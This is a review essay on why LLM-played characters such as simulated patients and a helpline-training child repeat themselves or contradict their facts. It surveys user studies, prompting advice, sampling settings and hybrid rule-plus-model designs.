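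There is better evidence that adding new facts risks introducing false ones. Kim and colleagues also searched the web for the places and organisations that characters mentioned. Characters on Character.ai, a commercial role-play service, made checkable claims in 66% of their turns, and on average 79% of the claims they confirmed passed the check. Another system, Twin 2K 500, made such claims in only 16% of its turns, and almost none were false. People made them in 51% of their turns and 95% passed, so it is possible to make many checkable claims and still be mostly right.

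If each new claim has a probability e of contradicting the character's case, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one contradiction in n claims is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, that is about 3% after three claims and 18% after twenty. Rewording an old claim adds much less risk, because the model doesn't have to invent anything. Mrs Hale can describe the tight band in five ways fairly safely, but she is more likely to be inconsistent if the student asks about her sister, her holidays and her tablets, none of which her designer has written down.

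## How do people react when a character repeats itself?

A designer could avoid most of those mistakes by keeping Mrs Hale strictly to her script, but she would then repeat herself more. In interviews and reviews, people complain about repetition, but the few studies that measured what people did, such as how many sessions they completed or whether they came back, found no clear harm. In one of them, repetition was associated with more use.

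### An agent that kept asking

In *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described their day to a voice assistant, which looked for free time when they could go for a walk. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies, but the goal of each reply was set by a state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. The assistant moved to another stage when it had recorded enough about the schedule, or when a second model judged that the user's message met a rule's condition.

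The researchers then interviewed the participants and split their comments into 221 statements. The most common theme, with 29 statements, was how natural the conversation felt. But 12 statements described the assistant looping when the participant pushed back. One person who had already given a fixed schedule was asked the same question about three times. Another, who had repeatedly told the assistant they didn't need its help, complained that "it insists on giving a time".

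In a further 17 statements, participants called the conversation too long, and the loops seem to have been a large part of the reason. People who got stuck in a loop wanted the conversation cut to two or three minutes, while a participant who didn't found it the "perfect length". Jayasiriwardene and colleagues regard the repetition as a symptom of inflexibility. If they are right, rewording the question wouldn't have helped much, because the person had already answered it. These are counts of statements, not people, so a few talkative participants may have made many of them. The study also didn't measure whether anybody gave up early.

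People have made similar complaints about other agents. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 11 of 22 participants felt that a chatbot called Day sometimes had its own agenda, largely because it kept asking questions. But one of them was also frustrated that Day changed the subject "every 5 answers", so changing the subject at fixed intervals doesn't solve the problem. Some users of the stress-management chatbot in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) found its follow-up questions useful, but one felt they had already answered some of them. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, the people the career agent pressed most for a decision ended up the most doubtful.

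All these agents ask questions, whereas Mrs Hale mostly answers them.

### Office Whispers

In *Dialogs with GenAI NPCs*, Zargham, Tonini and colleagues (2026) studied characters whose main job is to answer questions. Forty-eight people in Canada and the Netherlands spent up to 20 minutes in "Office Whispers", a virtual-reality game in which the player has lost a laptop and questions four colleagues aloud to find it. A language model wrote each colleague's lines from a profile. For eight of the game's ten puzzles, only one colleague knew the solution.

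Players gave the game an average of 5.75 out of 7. In the interviews, 28 said they most liked talking to the characters, and 16 valued being able to say whatever they wanted instead of choosing from a menu.

Players were disappointed mainly because the characters were unhelpful. Stock replies such as "Sorry, I don't know about that!" frustrated 14 players, and 13 said that characters gave them false information. The experimenters also saw characters give vague or invented answers to questions they should have been able to answer. One player noticed that conversations always ended with an offer of more help, which "made it seem programmed". Speech recognition caused trouble for 37 players, so some stock replies may have been responses to garbled questions.

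Players were fairly forgiving of invented answers. Six liked not knowing whether to believe a character, and one said that being lied to "just felt more human". The article doesn't report anybody enjoying the stock replies. The most common reason players gave for disliking a character, mentioned by 16, was a lack of helpful information. This suggests that "Sorry, I don't know about that!" annoyed them because it left them stuck, and that they might have minded it less in a conversation with nothing to solve. But Zargham and colleagues didn't record how many puzzles players solved or how long they took, so we can't tell whether the stock replies slowed them down.

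The experimenters also saw a character copy from errors in the conversation. After the software wrongly transcribed "clips" and "mailing" as "ships" and "sailing", the character addressed the player as a ship's captain and made pirate jokes from then on.

### Incoherent without being repetitive

Faults other than repetition can also make a character's dialogue seem poor. In *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients* (BaHammam, 2026), 41 dental students in eight groups typed questions to two simulated patients played by GPT-4o. BaHammam then rated the 16 transcripts from 1 to 6 on several qualities. Coherence, meaning that replies fitted the context and agreed with each other, had the lowest median rating, at 3, while relevance had the highest, at 5.

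Repetition wasn't the cause. The patients lost marks for coherence in two main ways:

- They got questions wrong when the prompt contained enough information but they had to work out the answer.
- They broke the limits of their role. Asked about "parafunctional habits", a patient denied having any and then explained that the term covered grinding or clenching the teeth. Patients also answered questions that only a dental examination could have settled.

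The patients also sounded less human because they often copied the wording of their prompts or, when the prompt didn't cover a question, said something no patient would. When one group asked where the patient lived, the patient replied, "I haven't mentioned my place of residence."

The students seemed happy anyway, with median ratings for satisfaction and confidence all at 4 or 5 out of 5. But the questionnaire covered the whole teaching session, including the instructor's feedback, so it doesn't show what they thought of the dialogue. The coherence score is also one person's opinion. When BaHammam rated the transcripts again two weeks later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (weighted kappa = 0.42).

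### Does repetition make people leave?

The best experiment on this is old, from the spring of 2023. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people to talk every day for two weeks to Marie, an animated interviewer who asked the same eight questions about depression each time. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group heard the same wording every day. For the second, Marie picked from 67 rewordings, which language models had written and a psychologist had checked. The third group heard the rewordings plus jokes, anecdotes and sympathetic remarks.

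| | Same wording | Reworded questions | Reworded, with small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sessions completed | 9.9 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| Completed at least seven sessions | 80% | 97% | 89% |
| Average daily rating of repetitiveness (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The differences favour rewording, but none is statistically significant. The only significant result on repetition was that people who had heard the same wording were more likely to mention the repetition in their written comments at the end (p = 0.029). With 35 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also paid people only if they completed seven sessions, which gave bored participants a reason to continue.

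The rewording changed only the questions, and some participants in the reworded groups still complained that Marie's feedback or the multiple-choice answers were repetitive. Opinions of the small talk were mixed, and one participant found Marie's stories about her life "ridiculously patronizing".

However, people's answers were less consistent with each other when the wording varied. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.76 for the original wording and 0.65 for the variants. Some variants had changed the subject slightly. For example, "How often have you felt depressed?" could become a question about changes in sleep. Still, scores in every group correlated strongly, at 0.80 or more, with scores on a second depression questionnaire.

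A second early study, *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), looked at people who were talking for fun. It compared 53 pairs of models on a public role-play platform. In each pair, one model had kept more of its new users than the other on at least six of seven days. The researchers sampled conversations with more than 37,000 users and checked which features correlated with higher retention.

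To measure repetition, they turned each of a character's T replies into an embedding u_t and calculated the share of neighbouring replies that were almost identical in meaning:

1/(T − 1) × (number of pairs with cos(u_t, u_(t+1)) > 0.95)

They expected repetition to drive users away, but the models with higher retention repeated themselves more. Much of this repetition was in descriptions of the scene and the character's actions, while the spoken words changed. For example, a character might still be leaning on the same wall while talking about something new. The result is weak evidence about Mrs Hale because she repeats a spoken line.

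Length may also explain part of it. Longer replies had the strongest link with retention, and descriptions of action were also linked to it. A long reply that is mostly scenery will probably resemble the one before it. Zhang and colleagues tested each feature separately, so they couldn't rule this out, and they note that their results are only correlations.

The same study found that consistency of personality was associated with higher retention, but consistency with the facts in a character's profile and variety of vocabulary had no significant effect. Only 14.2% of the excerpts mentioned those facts, and users were often making up new stories with the character. A medical student needs Mrs Hale's facts to be consistent, because the diagnosis depends on them. Users of companion apps also want some facts to stay the same. In the app-store reviews that *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026)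 analysed, they complained about having to remind characters of things they had already said. But reviews come from people who chose to write one, and they don't show how many people stopped using the app.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised tests on a much larger scale, which Meta ran while improving the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta gave each new model to a random group of users for a week, and seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased use. Meta treated "templated" replies as one of the two most common faults and asked its human raters about them throughout. It also reduced overused phrases by 60%, including "OMG", which had appeared in about 4% of replies.

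These tests can't isolate the effect of reducing repetition, because each new model changed many things at once. The one model of the eight that failed used far more emojis, which the team thought made replies seem templated, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. But the team blames the failure mainly on training that pushed the model too hard towards predicted user preferences, so the emojis may have been only a symptom.

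### When sameness is useful

Some repetition helps to make a character recognisable. Zhang and colleagues counted catchphrases as part of personality, one of the features linked to retention, so a character that kept using its catchphrases could score well on that feature, but they didn't test catchphrases separately. People also repeat themselves when they have something to get across. In the human conversations analysed in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, users repeated an average of 38.8% of the separate points they needed to make.

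In training, a character may not need to be very lifelike. Fourteen of 25 psychotherapy students in *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* said that their simulated patients didn't feel realistic. The article cites earlier research in which realism made little difference to learning, possibly because learning depends more on whether the exercise practises the right skill. *Digital Health Technologies in Professional Healthcare Training* warns that a fluent, plausible reply can still be wrong for the lesson. That risk is a good reason to give every student the same facts but a weaker reason to repeat one sentence, since a student who asks Mrs Hale about the night and hears about the tight band gets no practice in following up an answer.

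The argument for exact wording is stronger for safety messages. An expert can check a fixed reply to somebody in crisis before anyone receives it, and a dull reply is better than a harmful one. But none of these studies tested how a person in distress reacts to getting the same message twice. They might take it as a sign that nobody is listening, as people did with the assistant that offered to schedule their walk.

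### Openers, answers and refusals

People seem to mind some kinds of repetition more than others. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation requires. They treat stock openings, canned sympathy and repeated passages as separate faults, and note that reassurance or a repeated technical term can be appropriate. They also found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

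Repeated sympathy can become tiresome. In a pilot study reported in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants found an exercise-coaching chatbot more enjoyable and satisfying without empathy than with it. The empathetic version also seemed slightly less natural, and the researchers suggest this was because it expressed empathy in every message and wrote longer replies. Shorter replies may not solve this. Users of the coaching agent in *Bloom* (2025) often complained that it was wordy and repetitive, but it had seemed less supportive when its designers tried prompting it for shorter replies.

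The most consistent complaint is about agents that won't move on, which came up for the routine assistant, Day and the stress chatbot. All of that evidence is opinion, though, and much of it comes from small groups.

There is least evidence about repeating whole answers, which matters most for a scripted character. Some trainee therapists in *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities* said that repetitive or stereotyped phrasing made a virtual patient less authentic, while others praised the precision of its answers. In "Office Whispers", the stock reply was both repetitive and useless, so either problem could have caused the players' frustration. Researchers could separate the two by giving some students a Mrs Hale who answers every question properly in the same few phrases, and others a Mrs Hale who avoids answering in a new way each time.

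## Can a better-written prompt restore variety?

A designer wants neither version, and the easiest thing to try is a different prompt. A reply involves three decisions: recognising the situation, choosing the content and choosing the words. The usual prompt fixes mostly change the words. They can stop Mrs Hale from reusing a sentence, but the new sentence may not answer the question any better.

### Asking for variety

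OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* covers models that listen and speak directly. These models follow sample phrases closely, which keeps an agent on brand, but they may overuse the phrases and sound robotic. OpenAI's main remedy is a variety rule that tells the model, "Do not repeat the same sentence twice." Designers can adjust the rule's strictness, for example by allowing the same opening only once every few turns, and can list phrases the model must not vary. OpenAI also warns the model, in capitals above the sample phrases, not to always use them.

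The evidence consists of recordings in which the agent confirms everything with "Got it" before the rule is added and varies its confirmations afterwards. OpenAI also says it has seen the rule fix agents that only recited their sample phrases, but it gives no rates, so a designer can't tell how often the rule works or for how long. xAI's *Prompting Guide* recommends almost the same rule, also without figures.

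The variety rule would contradict "say exactly" in Mrs Hale's prompt, and OpenAI warns that conflicting instructions make its models perform worse. If the designer exempts the line about the tight band, the rule won't stop Mrs Hale from repeating it. If not, she may answer the question about the night with "There's a sort of tightness all round me, doctor", which rewords the line but still doesn't answer the question.

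A variety rule can also cover the fallback reply. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide*, written for a newer voice model, includes sample instructions that forbid the agent to use the same wording twice when asking someone to repeat unclear speech. Mrs Hale could vary "I don't know, doctor" in the same way, but rewording it would not make it more believable that she doesn't know whether she lives alone.

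### Fewer rules at a time

OpenAI describes two ways to organise a large set of conditions. The first is a state machine written into the prompt. Each state has a description, instructions, example lines and the conditions for moving to another state. In OpenAI's example, a snowboard shop's agent greets the caller, asks for a first name, then takes a phone number and reads it back digit by digit. The prompt contains all the states at once, and the model has to infer which one it is in.

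The second way is to replace the instructions at each stage:

1. The model receives only the instructions for the current stage, such as verifying the caller's account, and a tool for changing stage. (A tool is a function that the model can ask the software to run.)
2. When the model judges that the stage is complete, it calls the tool, which offers only the permitted next stages.
3. The software replaces the old instructions and tools with those for the new stage.

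Including only the current stage's rules in the prompt makes it easier for the model to recognize which rule applies, because it can't misapply a rule it no longer has. Facts can also stay out of the prompt until their stage begins. But the model still determines when a stage is over, and it can copy its earlier replies if they remain in the context.

OpenAI warns that too many rigid states can overload the model and make conversations feel robotic, but doesn't say how many is too many. Its newer guide advises designers to start with a minimal prompt, test it, and add instructions only for behaviour that fails. The newer model takes wording more literally, so "always" and "never" can have unintended effects. For example, an agent told to always ask for confirmation may ask permission even to look up an order. Mrs Hale's rule about "anything outside your case" is similarly broad.

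A prompt that works on one model may also fail on the next. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reported that voice commands in a planning program succeeded 98–100% of the time on the original model, about 75% on its successor and at most 20% on the next. This was one developer's test, and it measured tool calls rather than repetition, but it is a good reason to check for repetition again after changing models.

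Stages suit an agent that leads the conversation. Mrs Hale mostly answers questions, and a student may ask about cigarettes first and pain last, so her conditional rules need to depend on what the conversation has already covered.

### Symptoms in stages

*Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses a single prompt that contains conditions of this kind. The patient's file separates primary from secondary symptoms, and the patient may reveal the secondary ones only after several turns. Each of twelve personality traits has its own instructions. For instance, an anxious patient often asks for reassurance, and a stoic one plays symptoms down. A score from 1 to 5 sets the level of anxiety, and the patient's education and knowledge of health determine the vocabulary. The prompt also includes sample dialogues and prohibitions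 such as "NEVER reveal all symptoms at once".

The staging controls what the patient reveals and lets the model choose the words. It should reduce repetition because the patient still has something new to say late in the interview. The trait instructions describe a manner as actions that a designer can look for in a transcript. However, the model has to keep track of the turns, and the turn count is a crude guide to how much the patient should reveal. A student who asks about the right secondary symptom in the second question should probably get an answer.

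The evaluation was small. Five medical students gave the whole web application an average of 91.5 out of 100 for usability. Four physicians then held interviews of two to five minutes with three patients, each played by a different model, and rated them from 1 to 5:

| | Grok 3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds appropriately to follow-up questions | 4.75 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| Natural flow and pace | 4.25 | 4.0 | 3.25 |
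| Realistic uncertainty and memory lapses | 3.75 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant. The physicians agreed little with one another. Each model played a different case, so a low score may reflect the case rather than the model. The study had no patient without staged symptoms for comparison, and nobody counted repeated replies. The ratings suggest that such a prompt can produce a patient who copes with follow-up questions for a few minutes, but they don't show how much the staging contributed.

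### Words that should stay fixed

Some lines shouldn't vary, such as crisis messages and legal notices whose exact wording an expert has approved. OpenAI also requires its example agent to say this line whenever it hands a caller over to a person: "Thanks for your patience—I'm connecting you with a specialist now."

xAI uses the same hand-over line but treats a crisis differently. Its example prompt tells the agent to respond with empathy, direct the caller to emergency services or a crisis line, and transfer the call, without giving the words. The agent can then respond to what the person actually said, but nobody can check the message in advance. The career agent that Nepal and colleagues audited did use its prepared crisis wording, though in only a handful of cases.

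A model may change a line even when told to repeat it. OpenAI gives the example of a tool that returns a plain sentence about a verification email. The model sometimes paraphrases it, drops the end or adds an offer of further help. OpenAI recommends that the tool return a small record with labelled fields instead:

- `response_text`: the sentence to say
- `require_repeat_verbatim`: true

When the second field is true, the system prompt requires the model to output the text and nothing else. OpenAI says this works better because tool results in the model's training usually looked like such records, which makes it easier for the model to identify the words it has to reproduce. OpenAI again gives no success rates. The record fixes the exact words, but the model still has to recognise when to call the tool.

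### Turning up the temperature

A designer can also leave the prompt alone and raise the temperature, but this affects every token, including those in lines that must stay fixed. Suppose such a line has ten tokens, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model gets the whole line right 90% of the time. At 2, the probability of each right token falls to 0.91, and the model gets the whole line right only 38% of the time.

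Raising the temperature adds little variety of meaning before the text becomes incoherent. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different replies in a set. It excluded replies well below the model's usual quality. Raising the temperature of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 1 to 3 increased the model's score on everyday chat requests from 2.4 to at most 3.5. On stories, the score fell from 5.3 to 3.1 or less, because extreme temperatures made the writing incoherent.

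Tests with personas and conversations had similar results. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a Phi-3 model playing people from different social groups gave answers that were too uniform even at high temperatures, where it also gave more invalid answers. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), conversations between agents were generally most varied at moderate temperatures.

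The closest evidence on sample phrases comes from *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, in which language-model agents played a concert audience. At a temperature of 0.7, agents without personas often copied example messages from their instructions word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.2 restored only part of the variety.

Some recent models don't let designers set the temperature, and neither does the standard version of OpenAI's voice interface, according to OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API*. According to OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 5 accepts requests that set a temperature but ignores the value, so a designer could raise it, see no error and wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference.

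### Penalising repeated words

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) gives formulas for two common kinds, which a designer can combine. If x_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to

exp(x_i/T − α a_i − β f_i)

Here a_i is 1 if the token has appeared before and 0 if it hasn't, and f_i is the number of times it has appeared. So the presence penalty α applies once, and the frequency penalty β applies again with each use.

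In the earlier example, Mrs Hale's pain feels "tight" with a probability of 0.6, "heavy" with 0.3 and "sharp" with 0.1. If she has already said "tight" twice and β is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so she is now most likely to call the pain heavy. A penalty meant to vary her wording can therefore change her symptom, because it lowers the probability of any repeated word, whether the word belongs to a tiresome phrase or to a fact that has to stay the same. It also makes her less likely to say "chest" again. If the software counts only the tokens in the reply being written, the penalty doesn't make her any less likely to repeat a sentence from an earlier reply.

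Repetition penalties count individual tokens, not phrases. The model in *One Byte, One Token* (2026) is unusual in having only 256 basic tokens. Every common token appears within a few steps, so the penalties had no effect on the model's loops. Banning repeated sequences would have interfered with 41% of the steps in normal text.

Tests of repetition penalties may not count Mrs Hale's kind of repetition. *LZ Penalty* (2025) compared many penalty strengths, but it tested for endless loops of the kind a malfunctioning model produces. The judge's instructions excluded text that was "merely repetitive", as Mrs Hale's replies are.

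### Several replies to choose from

A more promising method is to have the model write several candidate replies and let the program pick one. Because the earlier candidates are in its context, the model can make the next one different. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that asking for several answers, either all at once or one after another, increased variety at comparable quality.

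*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) adds a request for the probability of each candidate. In one test that resembles role play, models given the personas of real people talked to another model trying to persuade them to donate to Save the Children. At each turn, the persona model wrote several replies and the program picked one, either at random or according to the stated probabilities. The characters' donations and the variety of their language came closer to those of the real participants, although their sentences were still more complex than the participants'. The evaluation didn't check whether the characters stayed consistent about facts.

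The probabilities may be unnecessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for them worked about as well as asking only for many answers, or slightly worse. Geng and colleagues found that on chat requests, Claude Opus 4.8 had a Vendi score of 1.8 when it wrote one reply at a time, 4.1 with stated probabilities and 7.9 with a plain list. For stories, only 19% of the list results met the quality standard. A patient's replies are short, so a list should suit them better.

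The program, rather than the model, should make random choices. When Geng and colleagues asked Claude to choose at random from its own options, it chose those in the middle of the list more often, and variety on chat requests fell by half. Their full method uses a random number generator to choose ideas, one after another, before the model writes anything. It produced the most variety, but judges accepted only 80% of Claude's chat replies, compared with 95% for ordinary ones. It would also be wrong for Mrs Hale, because it varies content and might put her pain in a different place each time. It would be more useful for inventing twenty different patients.

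A program can also choose a reply by comparing candidates with earlier replies. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a test of email agents, used a model to reword many messages, but the model kept starting them the same way. The researchers had it write six versions of each message and kept the one with the least-used opening. This is probably the most direct remedy for a character that begins every answer with "Oh, doctor", though it requires generating six replies to use one.

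*TalkMatrix* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2026) tested whether the program's method of choosing lines matters. A model wrote 16 candidate lines for each combination of six characters and six moments in a board game, such as winning or falling behind. The program then chose all 36 lines together, judging each set by whichever of these was weakest: how well the lines fitted their characters, how well they fitted the moments, how much the characters differed, or how much one character's lines differed between moments. A judge model scored these sets almost one point higher out of ten than random ones. Sets made by choosing the best-fitting line for each moment separately scored 0.6 points lower than random ones.

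A designer could use this method to prepare spare lines for Mrs Hale and check them before any student meets her, but the lines would still run out.

### Mrs Hale's new rules

The biggest gain for Mrs Hale should come from replacing her fixed lines with facts. Her designer might rewrite the prompt like this:

> You are Mrs Hale, 62, a retired school secretary. You are polite and a little frightened.
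>
> What you know: You have a pain like a tight band round your chest. It began this morning while you were carrying shopping upstairs, so you haven't had it overnight. You live alone. You take no tablets. You don't know whether your parents had heart trouble. You smoke ten cigarettes a day.
>
> 1. Answer the question the student has just asked, in your own words, with one or two of these facts. When you describe how the pain feels, use the word "tight".
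> 2. If the student asks for a fact you have already given, give the same fact more briefly.
> 3. The first time the student brings up smoking, deny it, even if the question assumes that you smoke. The next time, admit to ten a day.
> 4. If these facts don't answer a question about your health, say that you aren't sure.
> 5. If the student is upset or wants to stop, say exactly: "Let's stop there. Please talk to your tutor."

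| The student asks | With the old rules, she may say | With the new rules, she should say something like |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it hurt? | "It's like a tight band round my chest, doctor." | "Right round my chest, doctor." |
| What brings it on? | "It's like a tight band round my chest, doctor." | "I was taking my shopping upstairs when it started." |
| Is it worse at night? | "It's like a tight band round my chest, doctor." | "I couldn't tell you, it only came on this morning." |
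| Do you live alone? | "I don't know, doctor." | "Yes, it's just me." |
| Do you get through a packet a day? | "Only half a packet, doctor." | "Oh no, I don't smoke." |

The new rules specify the content of the patient's replies but let the model choose the wording, except for the word "tight", which the student needs for the diagnosis, and the line that ends the exercise. None of the tests above compared two such versions of a patient, so to compare them the designer would have to ask both the same questions several times and count the repeated replies and factual errors.

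Some faults are easy to predict. The model might give every fact about the pain in its first answer, which leaves little for the follow-up questions. It might invent details, such as telling the student that the pain kept her awake. It still has to keep track of whether smoking has already come up. And the second rule could give her a new habit of starting answers with "Like I said, doctor".

The last rule could do the most damage. A considerate student may tell Mrs Hale, "I'm upset to hear you're in so much pain," and the model may take this as the signal to end the exercise. The designer could narrow the rule to students who ask to stop, but then a student who says only "I feel faint" may get a reply about Mrs Hale's chest instead of help.

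## What happens when rules choose the content and a model writes the words?

Even with a narrower last rule for Mrs Hale, one model still has to work out what "I feel faint" means while it plays a frightened patient, so the change won't fully solve the problem. In a hybrid agent, explicit rules choose what the character says and a language model writes the sentence. *DIPSY* and the psychiatric patient with a trust level both work roughly this way. Lilobot, a simulated child, is a better test of the idea because its designers compared a version with stored answers to a hybrid one.

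People found the hybrid more human-like and liked it better. But the researchers didn't measure whether the child repeated itself less or stayed consistent.

### Lilobot with stored answers

Lilobot plays a child who contacts a helpline by chat about bullying at school. It trains volunteers for De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch children's helpline, who otherwise practise by taking turns playing the child. The trainee has to build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal, work towards it and wrap up, in that order. If the trainee skips ahead, for instance by suggesting a solution before showing any sympathy, the child may leave the chat.

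The child's reactions come from a belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a set of rules that represents a character's state of mind. Beliefs are what the child takes to be true, such as "the counsellor understands me", and each has a number for its strength. Desires are what the child wants, and an intention is a desire that the child has decided to act on. (An intention belongs to the child, whereas an intent is the category of the trainee's message.) The original version handled each message as follows:

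1. The software matched the message to an intent. "How does that make you feel?" counted as a question about feelings.
2. The rules updated the child's beliefs. This question made the child trust the trainee more, and a sympathetic remark added 0.1 to the belief that the counsellor understood.
3. The new beliefs determined which desire was active, and so what the child intended to do.
4. The program looked up the answer for that intent and state of mind. It had four versions of each answer and picked one at random, such as "It makes me sad... I really don't know what to do."

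If the message matched no intent, the child gave a default reply that depended on the active desire, such as "I want you to call my school."

In Denga's (2025) master's thesis, *Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors*, counsellors at De Kindertelefoon tried this version and found it realistic and useful for reflecting on their work. But they also said that the conversation felt unnatural, the answers were repetitive and the simulated child sometimes didn't reply at all. With four versions of an answer, a trainee who triggers that answer three times has a 63% chance of reading at least one version twice.

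### The hybrid version

Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, describe a hybrid that leaves the BDI rules as they were and adds a language model around them:

1. **Recognition.** The software turns the trainee's message into an embedding and finds the most similar of more than 2,000 labelled examples. A language model receives those few examples and chooses an intent, or "unknown" if none fits.
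2. **Rules.** If there is an intent, the rules update the child's state of mind and select an answer, exactly as before.
3. **Writing.** The model receives a short persona, the child's current goal, the trainee's message and all four stored versions of the answer. It has to write a new reply similar to them.
4. **Bypass.** If the intent is unknown, the model receives the same kind of prompt without the stored answers and makes up a suitable reply.

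The search in the first step saves time. An earlier prompt that didn't use it took about 30 seconds to return an intent.

The bypass replaces a default line that may have nothing to do with the question, but the rules can't be applied to a message without an intent, so the child's beliefs don't change. A trainee who finds an unusual way to be kind may get a warm reply and still not gain the child's trust. Because the child's words may not match its state of mind, it might sound content and still leave.

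The writing and bypass prompts printed in the thesis also contain no earlier messages. This removes one cause of repetition, since the model can't copy sentences that aren't in its context. But it also leaves the model with no record of which sentences to avoid repeating or which details it has invented. If the bypass gives the child a brother, the prompt for the next reply may not mention him.

### Why the model doesn't control the child's beliefs

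Denga first tried three models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mistral, in each part of the system. With the best prompt for recognising intents, Mistral got all 21 test messages right and Llama 3 got 20. GPT-4o mini recognised every intent but also assigned one to each of the two messages that had none, which would have kept the bypass from ever starting.

Telling the recognising model to think of itself as a bullied child made it slightly less accurate. The sample is tiny, but the result supports separating recognition from writing, because only the part that writes the reply needs to be in character.

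All three models were bad at updating the child's beliefs. They either broke the rules for changing them or invented new ones. The thesis gives no figures for this, and a current model could probably add 0.1 to the right number. Al Owayyed and colleagues also argue that language models aren't trained to translate a conversation into a numerical state of mind, and that the format of a prompt can bias the result.

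A more lasting reason for fixed rules is that the exercise has to teach something. With fixed rules, the same sequence of intents always changes the child's beliefs in the same way, so an instructor can trace why the child opened up or left. Even a model that changed the beliefs correctly nearly every time could be harder to check.

### Are the new lines as good as the old ones?

Before the main experiment, three students and one graduate, all in medicine or computer science, labelled messages and rated replies. None was a counsellor. The 12 test messages contained 14 intents. The hybrid's recogniser found all 14, the median person found 13, and the original recogniser found 12.

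The raters then scored 24 replies from 1 to 7 on whether they made sense and answered the message. The model's replies averaged 6.30 and the expert-approved ones 6.28. The thesis also reports that the model's replies averaged 6.50 when they were based on stored answers and about 6.1 when they came from the bypass. Two bypass replies scored below 4 on how well they fit a conversation about bullying. This is weak evidence that the stored answers helped, because the raters agreed little with one another and gave most replies nearly full marks.

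A hybrid has two chances to go wrong. It may misread the message, or it may read it correctly and then write something that changes the meaning of the answer. If r is the probability of recognising the message and k the probability of keeping the meaning, the chance of a correct reply is

r × k

Stored answers always keep their meaning, so their k is 1. The original's r was 12/14, or 0.86, in this small test, so a hybrid that recognises everything is more reliable if its wording keeps the meaning more than 86% of the time. A designer could also combine the better recogniser with the stored answers, which would give both advantages with less variety, but nobody tested this.

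### The experiment

In January and February 2025, 37 people played the counsellor with both versions, for 15 minutes each and in random order. They rated statements about the child from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The averages and p-values are the same in the paper and the thesis:

| | Hybrid | Stored answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a human | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Behaves naturally | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.18 |
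| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Overall experience | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

When they had to choose, 26 preferred the hybrid and 11 the original (p = 0.02).

Al Owayyed and colleagues rely mainly on a Bayesian analysis, which estimates the probability that the hybrid was really better. The probability was 97.5% for human-like behaviour, 98.8% for attitude, 90.5% for naturalness and 84.5% for engagement. They conclude that the hybrid was more believable, whereas the thesis claims only partial support because naturalness didn't differ significantly. The thesis is more convincing, because a strict correction for testing four main measures would require p to be below 0.0125, and none of the four p-values is that low.

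The effects were also modest, with average differences of 0.35 standard deviations for human-like behaviour and 0.40 for attitude. These figures come from dividing each t-value by the square root of the number of participants. The thesis lists effect sizes of 0.12 or less, which don't fit its own averages. Even the hybrid's score for naturalness was close to neutral. Engagement may have had little room to improve, since people already found it absorbing to help a child in trouble.

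Order may have mattered too. Most people preferred the hybrid whichever version they met first, but the majority was larger among those who met the original first (15 of 19) than among those who met the hybrid first (11 of 18). Some people may have done better in their second conversation and attributed the improvement to the child, though in groups this small the difference could be chance.

#### A slow child and inexperienced counsellors

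The hybrid ran on a server with no graphics processor and replied so slowly that the researchers added a random wait of 15 to 25 seconds to the original to match. This made the comparison of wording fair but put the original at a disadvantage as a product, because trainees would normally get its answers much sooner. People complained about slow replies more often with the original, perhaps because a long wait for a stock sentence is especially annoying. Better hardware would largely remove both the delay and the memory limit that forced the team to use a small model, Llama 3.2.

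The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, not counsellors. They had university degrees, as the helpline requires of its own volunteers, and had watched a short video on the five phases. The people who had originally complained about repetition didn't try the hybrid.

#### What the two versions can't show

The hybrid differed from the original in its recognition, its wording and its bypass, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes people liked. If they liked the recognition, they preferred the hybrid because the child understood them, and variety mattered little.

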